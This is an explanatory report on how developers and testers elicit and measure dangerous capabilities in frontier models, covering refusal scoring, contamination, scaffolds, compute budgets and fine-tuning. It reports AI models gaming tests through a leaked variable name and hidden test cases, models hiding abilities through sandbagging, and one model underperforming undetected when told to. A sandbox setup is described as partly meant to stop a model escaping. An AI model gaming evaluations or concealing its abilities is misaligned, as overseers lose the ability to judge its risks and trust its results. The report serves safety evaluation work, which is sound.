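ProtocolQA tests models on faulty versions of published laboratory protocols. Astra refused about 4% of the questions, so counting every refusal as correct raises its score only from 41.36% to 45.37%, which is still below the 54% threshold.

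The table gives all four of OpenAI's High-level biology tests. The figures with refusals left out apply SecureBio's method to OpenAI's results.

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
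| Unpublished protocols | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra on virology and got a score of 57.8%, excluding refusals, about two points below the figure in the table. A difference of that size between two models means little if different testers ran the tests.

Leaving refusals out of the score works badly when a model refuses most of a test. On SecureBio's questions about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% and still outscored GPT-5.5, which answered nearly all of them and got 64.7%. The questions Opus 4 answered may have been the easier ones. Counting refusals as correct doesn't help either, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. It is better to repeat the test on a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer without refusing.

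A rise in refusals can also look like a rise in ability. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training. Anyone comparing model generations should therefore check the refusal rates as well as the adjusted scores.

Models sometimes submit an answer even when they refuse. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of its attempts at one of SecureBio's DNA-design tasks, but it typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On a protein-design task, it said it was refusing in every run but still earned some credit. SecureBio's corrected score for that kind of task excludes such runs, so it leaves out some evidence of the model's ability.

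### Memorised answers and leaked clues

A model may have seen a test's questions or answers during training, which is called contamination. ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark, shows how hard it can be to judge the effect. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a description of a flaw, the code that fixed it and standard tools, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. The benchmark tracks progress with 16 markers, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choice.

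Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026). Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on only 2 of the flaws, according to the security company Bugcrowd.

Astra had five attempts at each flaw and needed only one full success for full marks, so a perfect score can include failed attempts. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, a model would have about a two-in-three chance of scoring 100%.

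OpenAI also says that the score may be inflated, because the 41 flaws were already public and Astra may have encountered them in training. In one task, Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different publicly known flaw and used that one to run its code.

ExploitBench asks developers not to train on its held-out targets and to disclose any earlier exposure. This helps prevent deliberate training, but a developer may not know everything about V8 in the many web pages its model was trained on.

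OpenAI therefore built a second set using only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra's results on the two sets are hard to compare because the new flaws may be harder to exploit, and because a rate of code execution is a stricter measure than a score that gives credit for partial progress.

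During the second test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised from public reports. The original 100% is a poor measure of Astra's skill, but the newer results are strong evidence that the skill is real.

Clues in the test environment can also inflate a score. OpenAI used to test protein-binding prediction by giving models five similar candidates, exactly one of which was a true binder. The models weren't supposed to know how many binders there were, but a variable name in the test software contained the phrase "single_true", and some versions of the model saved during training inferred the number from it. If a model had to identify the exact set of binders, the clue would have raised a blind guess's chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 5, or 20%. The clue alone could therefore have brought a model much closer to the indicative threshold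 of 30%.

OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts of the models' work, and it is retiring the test. The released version of Astra scored 0.0%, so the clue evidently did not inflate its result. But naming one candidate at random each time would score about 20%, which suggests that Astra was answering in some other way, perhaps by naming several candidates or none. A tester should find out why it scored zero before treating the result as evidence that it lacks the ability.

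A model's shortcuts can make its test score almost impossible to interpret. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. The DeepLearning.AI article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often reached correct answers through shortcuts such as using hidden test cases. METR estimated 11.3 hours if shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

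One remedy is to build a version of the test with fewer shortcuts and compare the results. SecureBio did this for its virology test. Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new version, so shortcuts probably explain little of its score.

### When every new model passes

A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the models that matter. This happens most clearly when scores reach the maximum. Keeping the questions private does not prevent this. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, and uses privately written programs to avoid contamination. With four attempts per task, Astra still solved 99.2%, up from 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

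Models can reach the top score on a new test almost at once. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, which has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test on it, but GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed all 12.

A test can also lose its value for release decisions while scores are still well below 100%. On the virology test, GPT-5.5 scored 52%, GPT-6 Astra about 58% and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%. The test still ranks the models, but all of them are far above the 31% threshold, so another score above it does not help a developer decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than the last one. Comparing models with people no longer helps either, since GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's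 knowledge tests.

OpenAI has retired two saturated tests that it used for the High level in cybersecurity. It is also considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests, the ones on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols. That would leave the virology test, which Astra passes easily, and ProtocolQA, which it fails. Because those results conflict, a developer would need deeper tests to decide whether the model reaches the High level in biology.

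A saturated test is still useful for identifying weaker models. If a small, cheap model fails a test that every frontier model passes, and refusals or faulty equipment do not explain the failure, the model is probably considerably less capable than they are.

### Checklist for a reported score

1. Find out which version of the model the testers used and whether its safeguards were on.
2. Calculate the score with refusals counted as wrong, left out and counted as right. If these results fall on different sides of the threshold, treat the test as undecided.
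3. Check the tools, the time or token limit, and the number of attempts. Note whether the score is an average or counts only the best attempt.
4. Compare the date of the test material with the model's knowledge cutoff, and look for results on newer or private material.
5. See whether anyone read the transcripts, especially if the score is close to zero or to the maximum.
6. Look up how earlier models did. If they all passed, look for a harder test.
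7. If the score is low, look for deeper testing or a close comparison with a thoroughly tested model before accepting that the capability is absent.

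## Adding tools, scaffolding and computing budget

After the first-pass tests, testers leave the model itself unchanged but give it tools, scaffolding and a larger computing budget. Starting with the cheapest changes makes sense.

### Prompts, tools and the agent loop

Better prompts help when a model can do a task but misinterprets the instructions. Testers can include a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) or ask the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The Frontier Model Forum recommends using these techniques consistently on every model in a comparison, and repeating a test with different wordings in case the score depends on one of them. A prompt should also specify the answer format. When METR (2026) compared coding agents in February, its scoring software rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Improving prompts takes little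 beyond the testers' time, so it is nearly always worth doing.

Without tools, a model can write a program but can't run it, and it has to guess what a file contains. A basic set of tools includes a command line, a Python interpreter, a text editor and web search. Testers should add any other tool the task requires and a real attacker would have. Tools may add nothing to the score on a test of pure knowledge, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on specialist biology questions.

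Tools can also make a test riskier to run. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known software flaws, has a version that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software. OpenAI used that version for Astra, partly to make it harder for the model to cheat or escape the test environment. A user could give the model internet access and extra software, so the score may understate what it could do for them.

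In the simplest kind of agent loop, known as ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action. A loop is worth the extra computing for almost any task with several steps, because a model that receives an error message can try to fix the error. The model processes its record of earlier steps again each time it acts, so longer runs use more computing, and a single run can use millions of tokens.

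Eventually the record becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the scaffold needs some form of memory. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used compaction, in which the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary written by the model whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Short tasks don't need this, but without it a long run may stop early, or the model may lose the record of what it has already tried.

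### Repeated attempts

Some failures are bad luck. A model may choose an unpromising approach on one attempt and a good one on the next. Testers therefore report two figures: *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has a chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each of 20 independent attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 64%.

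Twenty attempts can be cheap. In the cybersecurity tests described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so 20 attempts at the average cost would come to about $200. In a July review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) gives the expected cost of one success as the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. For a $10 attempt with a 5% chance of success, that is also $200.

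Real attempts are not independent, because they share a model, a prompt and a target and often fail for the same reason. If the model lacks necessary knowledge on the first attempt, it will probably lack it on the twentieth.

Averaging over tasks causes a similar error. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and no chance of solving the rest. Its average is 5%. If it had a 5% chance on every task, 20 attempts at each would solve about 64% of them, but this model would solve only about 44%. And if the model scored 5% because it always solved one task in 20 and never solved the others, retries would add nothing.

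It is safer to estimate pass@k separately for each task and then take the average. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a pass@5 of 50%.

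A model's average success rate can be much lower than the share of tasks it solves at least once. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved nine of the ten long cyberattack tasks in CyScenarioBench at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Since it never solved the tenth task, its average on the other nine must have been about 66%. The 59% is more relevant to an attacker with only one chance, while the nine out of ten is more relevant to one who can keep trying.

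Retries help an attacker who can tell when one has worked. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can tell, because the attack either gives them control or doesn't. They can also fail in private as often as they like. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

A beginner with 20 different answers to a laboratory problem may not know what a correct result looks like, and checking each answer could take days and use up materials. For laboratory advice, pass@1 is usually a better measure of the danger. Earlier research quoted in METR's review supports distinguishing such problems from ones where answers can be checked automatically. AlphaCode, a programming system, went from solving almost no problems on its first try to solving more than 15% with 1,000 tries and more than 30% with a million. Where no automatic check was available,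 common ways of choosing the best answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

An agent that learns from its failures can do better than the formula predicts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting raised the score by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Testers should give this kind of feedback only if a real attacker could get it.

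### Parallel agents and longer runs

Running several agents separately on the same task is like making repeated attempts, but it finishes sooner. Agents that cooperate can also divide up the work. For example, one agent might ask others to search different parts of a large program, so that none of them has to keep the whole program in memory. Using several agents is worthwhile when a task splits naturally into parts or time is short, but it helps less when every step depends on the one before.

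Longer runs help when a model is making progress but reaches its token limit before it finishes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, in both cybersecurity and software engineering. A small limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The 32-step attack on a simulated network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

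Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on five benchmarks, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table gives average gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Gain from the extended limit | Further gain from splitting it among ten attempts |
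|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

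The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts solved it. For HealthBench, the researchers set a pass mark for this comparison. A patient given ten pieces of advice might not know which was right, so much of the 28-point gain there would be useless in practice.

Splitting the token budget across several attempts did little to improve results in mathematics and software engineering, where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Multi-step cyberattacks also build on earlier steps, so testers should probably give each attempt enough tokens to make progress before adding more attempts.

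### How much the scaffold matters

The most careful recent comparison of scaffolds comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, who published hypotheses before collecting the data. GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace tested five models on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each question and three scaffolds:

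- *Simple loop.* The model alternates between reasoning and acting, as in ReAct.
- *Three roles.* The model acts as a planner that breaks down the task, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- *Plan, then execute.* The model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

An error in Anthropic's software interface ended 314 of the 6,255 planned runs. The table excludes those runs and gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 1, then Level 2.

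| Model | Simple loop | Three roles | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 / 56 | 81 / 84 | 84 / 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 / 52 | 79 / 74 | 79 / 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 / 31 | 48 / 51 | 23 / 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79 / 69 | 83 / 75 | 84 / 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 / 76 | 84 / 78 | 85 / 82 |

The largest difference is Opus's 28-point gain on the harder questions when using three roles instead of the simple loop. This probably overstates the effect. The interface error occurred where the software had trimmed web addresses from the record of earlier steps, which happens in long runs, so the missing runs may have involved harder questions than average. Counting the missing runs as failures reduces the gain to 14 points.

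The simple loop also had different tools, with a web browser instead of web search and no text editor, so the 28 points combine the effects of the loop and the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, which makes differences between them easier to attribute to the scaffold. Opus did about equally well with both on the harder questions. Haiku scored 26 points higher with three roles, Gemini scored 11 points higher with a plan, and no scaffold was best for every model.

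More structure sometimes made no difference or lowered scores. On the easier questions, Opus did as well with the simple loop as with either alternative, and planning first halved Haiku's score. GPT-5.5 gained less than two points from the three roles on the harder questions, too little to distinguish from chance. Starace had predicted that planning first would help most with questions that involved reading files, but the data did not support this.

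Starace also expected the most capable models to depend least on their scaffold. This was true within the Claude family on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, so a developer can't assume that scaffolding will matter less for its next model. But Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning in every run, and a model that plans in its own reasoning might gain less from a scaffold that plans for it.

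METR's February comparison found almost no benefit from scaffolds built for commercial use. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, did not perform significantly better than they did in METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Both products are designed for a person to check in on the work, but nobody did so during METR's tasks. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus completed its four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

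An older result shows how much careful work can add to a model's score. Starace cites a 2025 paper by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with low effort and 62.2% with high effort on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The lower score alone would have missed almost half of what the model could do.

A sensible minimum is two scaffolds that work in different ways, chosen separately for each model. When testers compare many scaffolds on a small test, the best score may be due to luck, so they should run that scaffold again on new tasks before relying on the score.

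### Plotting score against budget

Testers can draw a whole curve of score against budget from a single set of runs. They give every run a generous limit and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget t is then

S(t) = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

The budget goes on the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling takes up the same width. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so the results form a roughly straight line.

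The early part of a long run may not show how well a model would do on a small budget, because an agent told it has 100 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 10 million. METR advises telling agents their budget and how they will be scored. A sudden rise in score just before the limit is also a warning sign, because the agent may have rushed to submit an answer as its tokens ran out.

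Testers can measure how fast a score is still rising by dividing the gain between two budgets by the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget. In the earlier table, TerminalBench's score rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew only from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. That is about 9 points per tenfold increase, not far below FrontierMath's 11.7.

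If the score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, it is a lower bound. The model would probably have done better with more tokens, but the results don't show how much better, since the curve might flatten soon afterwards. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, testing only with the smaller budget would wrongly place the model well below it. The developer should raise the token limit and test again, or treat the question as open.

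A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, but a cap on turns, a time limit or poor memory in the test setup can also stop progress while the model still has tokens left. In AISI's tests on the 32-step network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Testers should read the transcripts of stalled runs and try another scaffold before concluding that the model can go no further.

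On a small test, it is hard to tell whether scores are still rising with the computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak if the score rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. Their FrontierMath test had 12 problems, each run five times under a given set of conditions. If just one of those 60 runs succeeded during the last doubling, the rate would be about 5.5, well above the cut-off. Testers should therefore also report how many runs succeeded near the budget limit.

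The effect of a larger token budget differs by field. When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's measured ability on software tasks barely changed. In cybersecurity, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. AISI also estimates that the longest cyber task a frontier model can complete 80% of the time would take a person roughly 2 hours if the model has 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours if it has 50 million.

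The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Over the past year, AISI's trend for cyber tasks was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by plotting the average cost of a success against the budget for each run. The cost starts high because very short runs rarely succeed, then falls, and eventually rises again as more tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point marks the most economical budget, which suits an attacker who wants many cheap successes. But a well-funded attacker with one valuable target would keep going, so a test that stops there could miss the tasks that only long runs solve.

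### Astra's long autonomous tests

OpenAI's most demanding cyber tests of Astra combined most of these methods. The company's experts asked the model to find unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and use them to break in. Astra ran in the standard Codex software with web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents that take on parts of the task). It also had the targets' source code, working copies of the programs, and common research tools such as debuggers.

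The experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas, point Astra towards a likely weakness or steer it away from a dead end. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours and its first working attack on the browser after 29 hours.

If OpenAI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded a failure on the browser. Elapsed time also understates the effort, since 64 subagents working for 29 hours would add up to more than 1,800 agent-hours. But the scaffold was a standard product, so another user with the same access to the model would not have had to build special software.

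The ban on hints suits OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns what a model can do without human help, but it makes the test less informative about a skilled attacker working with the model. OpenAI notes that most AI-assisted research of this kind involves a person who directs the agent and supplies ideas. To measure the uplift for that person, testers would have to run a trial in which experts could guide the model.

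## Fine-tuning, and when to stop looking for more capability

Unlike better prompts or scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, testers train the model on worked examples, called demonstrations, so that it learns to answer in the same way. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. Testers can therefore use reinforcement learning even when they have no one to write good demonstrations, as long as they have a reliable way to recognise good answers.

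### What prompting can miss

The quality of a model's answers can depend on details unrelated to the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The models could do better, but those users' prompts didn't reveal it. Nobody can try every prompt, so a series of failed prompts doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

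Later training can also hide an ability without removing it. In controlled experiments, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning changed a model's underlying abilities very little, and that further fine-tuning could restore an ability that seemed lost.

When a score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls understanding this difference essential for capability evaluation. The difference matters most when users can only send prompts, because they can't reach an ability that the testers had to teach. Users who can train the model themselves can also teach it that ability.

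How much of a model has to change before it shows a behaviour can be a clue to whether the behaviour was already there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes tests on Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model known to have a hidden tendency to express distress. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters brought out this tendency about as strongly as training all of them. Teaching the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. These behaviours are habits rather than skills, so the result is only suggestive for dangerous abilities.

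### Three kinds of fine-tuning

*Removing refusals* produces a helpful-only model. It reveals ability that refusals hide, but it isn't meant to add any.

*Teaching the format and tools* means showing the model how to submit an answer, use a browser or run a command. This corrects clumsy mistakes, such as saving a sound analysis in a file that the marking software can't read.

*Training on the dangerous domain* makes the model better at biology or security problems by training it on them. The data doesn't have to be overtly harmful. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that training for ordinary scientific or cybersecurity skills could have the same effect.

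A threat actor's access to the model determines which of these they could do. With open weights, all three are possible. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, assumes an attacker who chooses the data, the training objective and the number of updates. Removing refusals doesn't require training skills, because others have already published "uncensored" copies of many open models. Domain training is harder. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

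When customers fine-tune through an API, they send in data and the company trains the model without handing over the weights. The company can reject a suspicious dataset or mix in its own safety examples. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) warns that even harmless-looking data can remove safeguards, and that dangerous datasets may be much harder to spot than dangerous prompts. Testers should therefore assume that some customers will manage to remove refusals. Customers can also train the model on formats and tools, since the service is meant for that. They can realistically train it in a specific domain to the extent that their data resembles legitimate work, as a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions would.

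Someone who steals a model's weights can modify the model as freely as someone who downloads an open one. Fewer people would have the stolen copy, but a group able to rob a frontier developer could probably afford to train it further in a specific domain. A developer can reasonably assume that good security makes theft less likely, but it should still find out what a thief could do with the model.

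### Testing elicitation on models with a known hidden ability

Testers can't tell whether an elicitation method works unless they already know what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. The score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

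The main experiments tested models of about 7 billion parameters on coding, mathematics, critiques of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from.

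Poor demonstrations limited how much ability the locked models recovered, no matter how many were used. Models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations did better than that model but often stayed far below their own full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same weakness in using fine-tuning as evidence that a model lacks an ability, and suggests conservative thresholds to compensate. The problem will grow as models surpass the experts who would write the demonstrations.

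Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the performance on coding and critiques but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the 2025 study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, failed, and the study recommended fine-tuning.

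Le and colleagues partly overturn the verdict on steering. The earlier method added a fixed push to the internal signals. Theirs sets the relevant signal to the value it has when the model answers honestly. Let h be the model's internal state (a long list of numbers), v a direction of length 1 that separates honest answers from withheld ones, and t* the honest value along that direction. The new state is

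h − (h · v)v + t*v

The subtraction removes the current value, and the last term adds the honest one. On eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest scores on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. The lock behaved like a switch, and a push too small to flip it changed almost nothing.

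The method needs an example of honest behaviour to copy. Le and colleagues used the password to get one from each of the eleven locked models, but a tester facing a real hidden ability wouldn't have a password. A direction found for one way of inducing underperformance also didn't work on another, and the method failed against circuit-breaking, a defence that redirects the model's internal signals. Supervised fine-tuning therefore remains the default, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach.

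### When testers don't know what is hidden

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which hid an ability on some tests. Another team had to work out which two. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the testers had classified only one of the five correctly, and had wrongly judged that all three harmless models were hiding an ability. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they classified two correctly.

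Training worked very well for recovering ability, though. One correct demonstration restored both hiding models' full performance on the task it came from. For one model, code-named Oak, the researchers confirmed this only after the game, because the testers had run out of time to set up training on tasks that used tools. Detecting the hiding models was harder because training also improved some harmless models, two of them by 10 percentage points.

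Training models to stop refusing did not raise any model's score and lowered most of them. Some earlier studies had found that training could recover hidden performance, but they often used training data closer to the tests. A helpful-only model is therefore a poor check for hidden ability in general, because it no longer openly refuses but may still quietly underperform.

The choice of training task mattered too. Oak underperformed only on a cybersecurity test, and demonstrations from other kinds of task didn't help. A single demonstration from the cybersecurity task raised its score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The training evidently did more than remove the password lock, so testers can't use the size of an improvement to measure how much capability was hidden.

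Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely train models on tasks like those in the test, even when they don't suspect a model of hiding abilities. They warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. The two models in their study that hid abilities came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. For open-ended research, there may be nobody who can write a reference answer.

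OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to, so evaluators can't tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks an ability or is underperforming. If the score stays low after good training on similar tasks, it is more likely that the model lacks the ability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Since it could not take the weights back after release, it first tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn the larger model into. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned that model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

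They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some adjustment the model kept its general ability. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and a browser and used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems.

The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Part of the gain came from new ability, but most came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The trained version still fell short of experts at correcting laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data to address that weakness.

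In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The original model never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. On the hardest professional challenges, the gain from training was within the margin of error. Without hints, every version scored zero on the simulated networks, as did OpenAI's closed model o3. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands.

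The researchers then tried other methods on the cyber tests, including supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be feasible against a private copy of a program, but hardly against a live system.

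The fine-tuned gpt-oss model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and below it on all the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

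The researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so their comparison probably underestimated the other open models and overestimated the danger gpt-oss added. But their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and a real attacker might do better on both. The study measured what one skilled team achieved with a particular set of methods, so "worst case" overstates what it established.

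Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could reach the High level in small steps, which is a good reason to give the fixed threshold priority over comparisons with existing models.

### Astra's scores without refusals

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of Astra alongside the standard one:

| Test | Standard | Helpful-only | Indicative threshold |
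|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on SHP2, a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Virus evolution in bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Protein binding (retiring) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

Removing refusals raises a score only if the model was refusing. The SHP2 test asks for predictions about a well-studied human protein, which isn't itself dangerous, so the standard model may rarely have refused. In that case, the two versions differ mainly in their training. Training a model to comply can slightly damage its other skills (the auditing game showed a more dramatic case), and small differences can also be due to chance. The drop from 0.40 to 0.35 therefore isn't evidence that refusals help with protein prediction.

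OpenAI reports the higher of the two SHP2 scores, which is right because the threshold concerns what the model can do at its best. Both versions are below the threshold on all four tests, so the choice of score doesn't change the verdict.

Testing a helpful-only model would be more informative on the High-level tests, where Astra refused far more often. On the tacit-knowledge test, it would give a single score instead of the wide range between Astra's unadjusted and adjusted scores. The release decision didn't depend on this testing, because OpenAI was already treating Astra as High in biology.

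Helpful-only training also differs from training on the domain, and OpenAI acknowledges that further fine-tuning could bring out more capability than its tests did. The distance to the threshold gives some reassurance. Astra scored 0.40 on SHP2, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and would need another 0.20 to reach the threshold. On cell entry it did about as well as its predecessor and remains 0.30 short.

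### How much effort is enough

Testers can always try another method of raising a model's score. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say testers should look for the score a model could reach with an amount of improvement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". That improvement includes fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation when the model answers.

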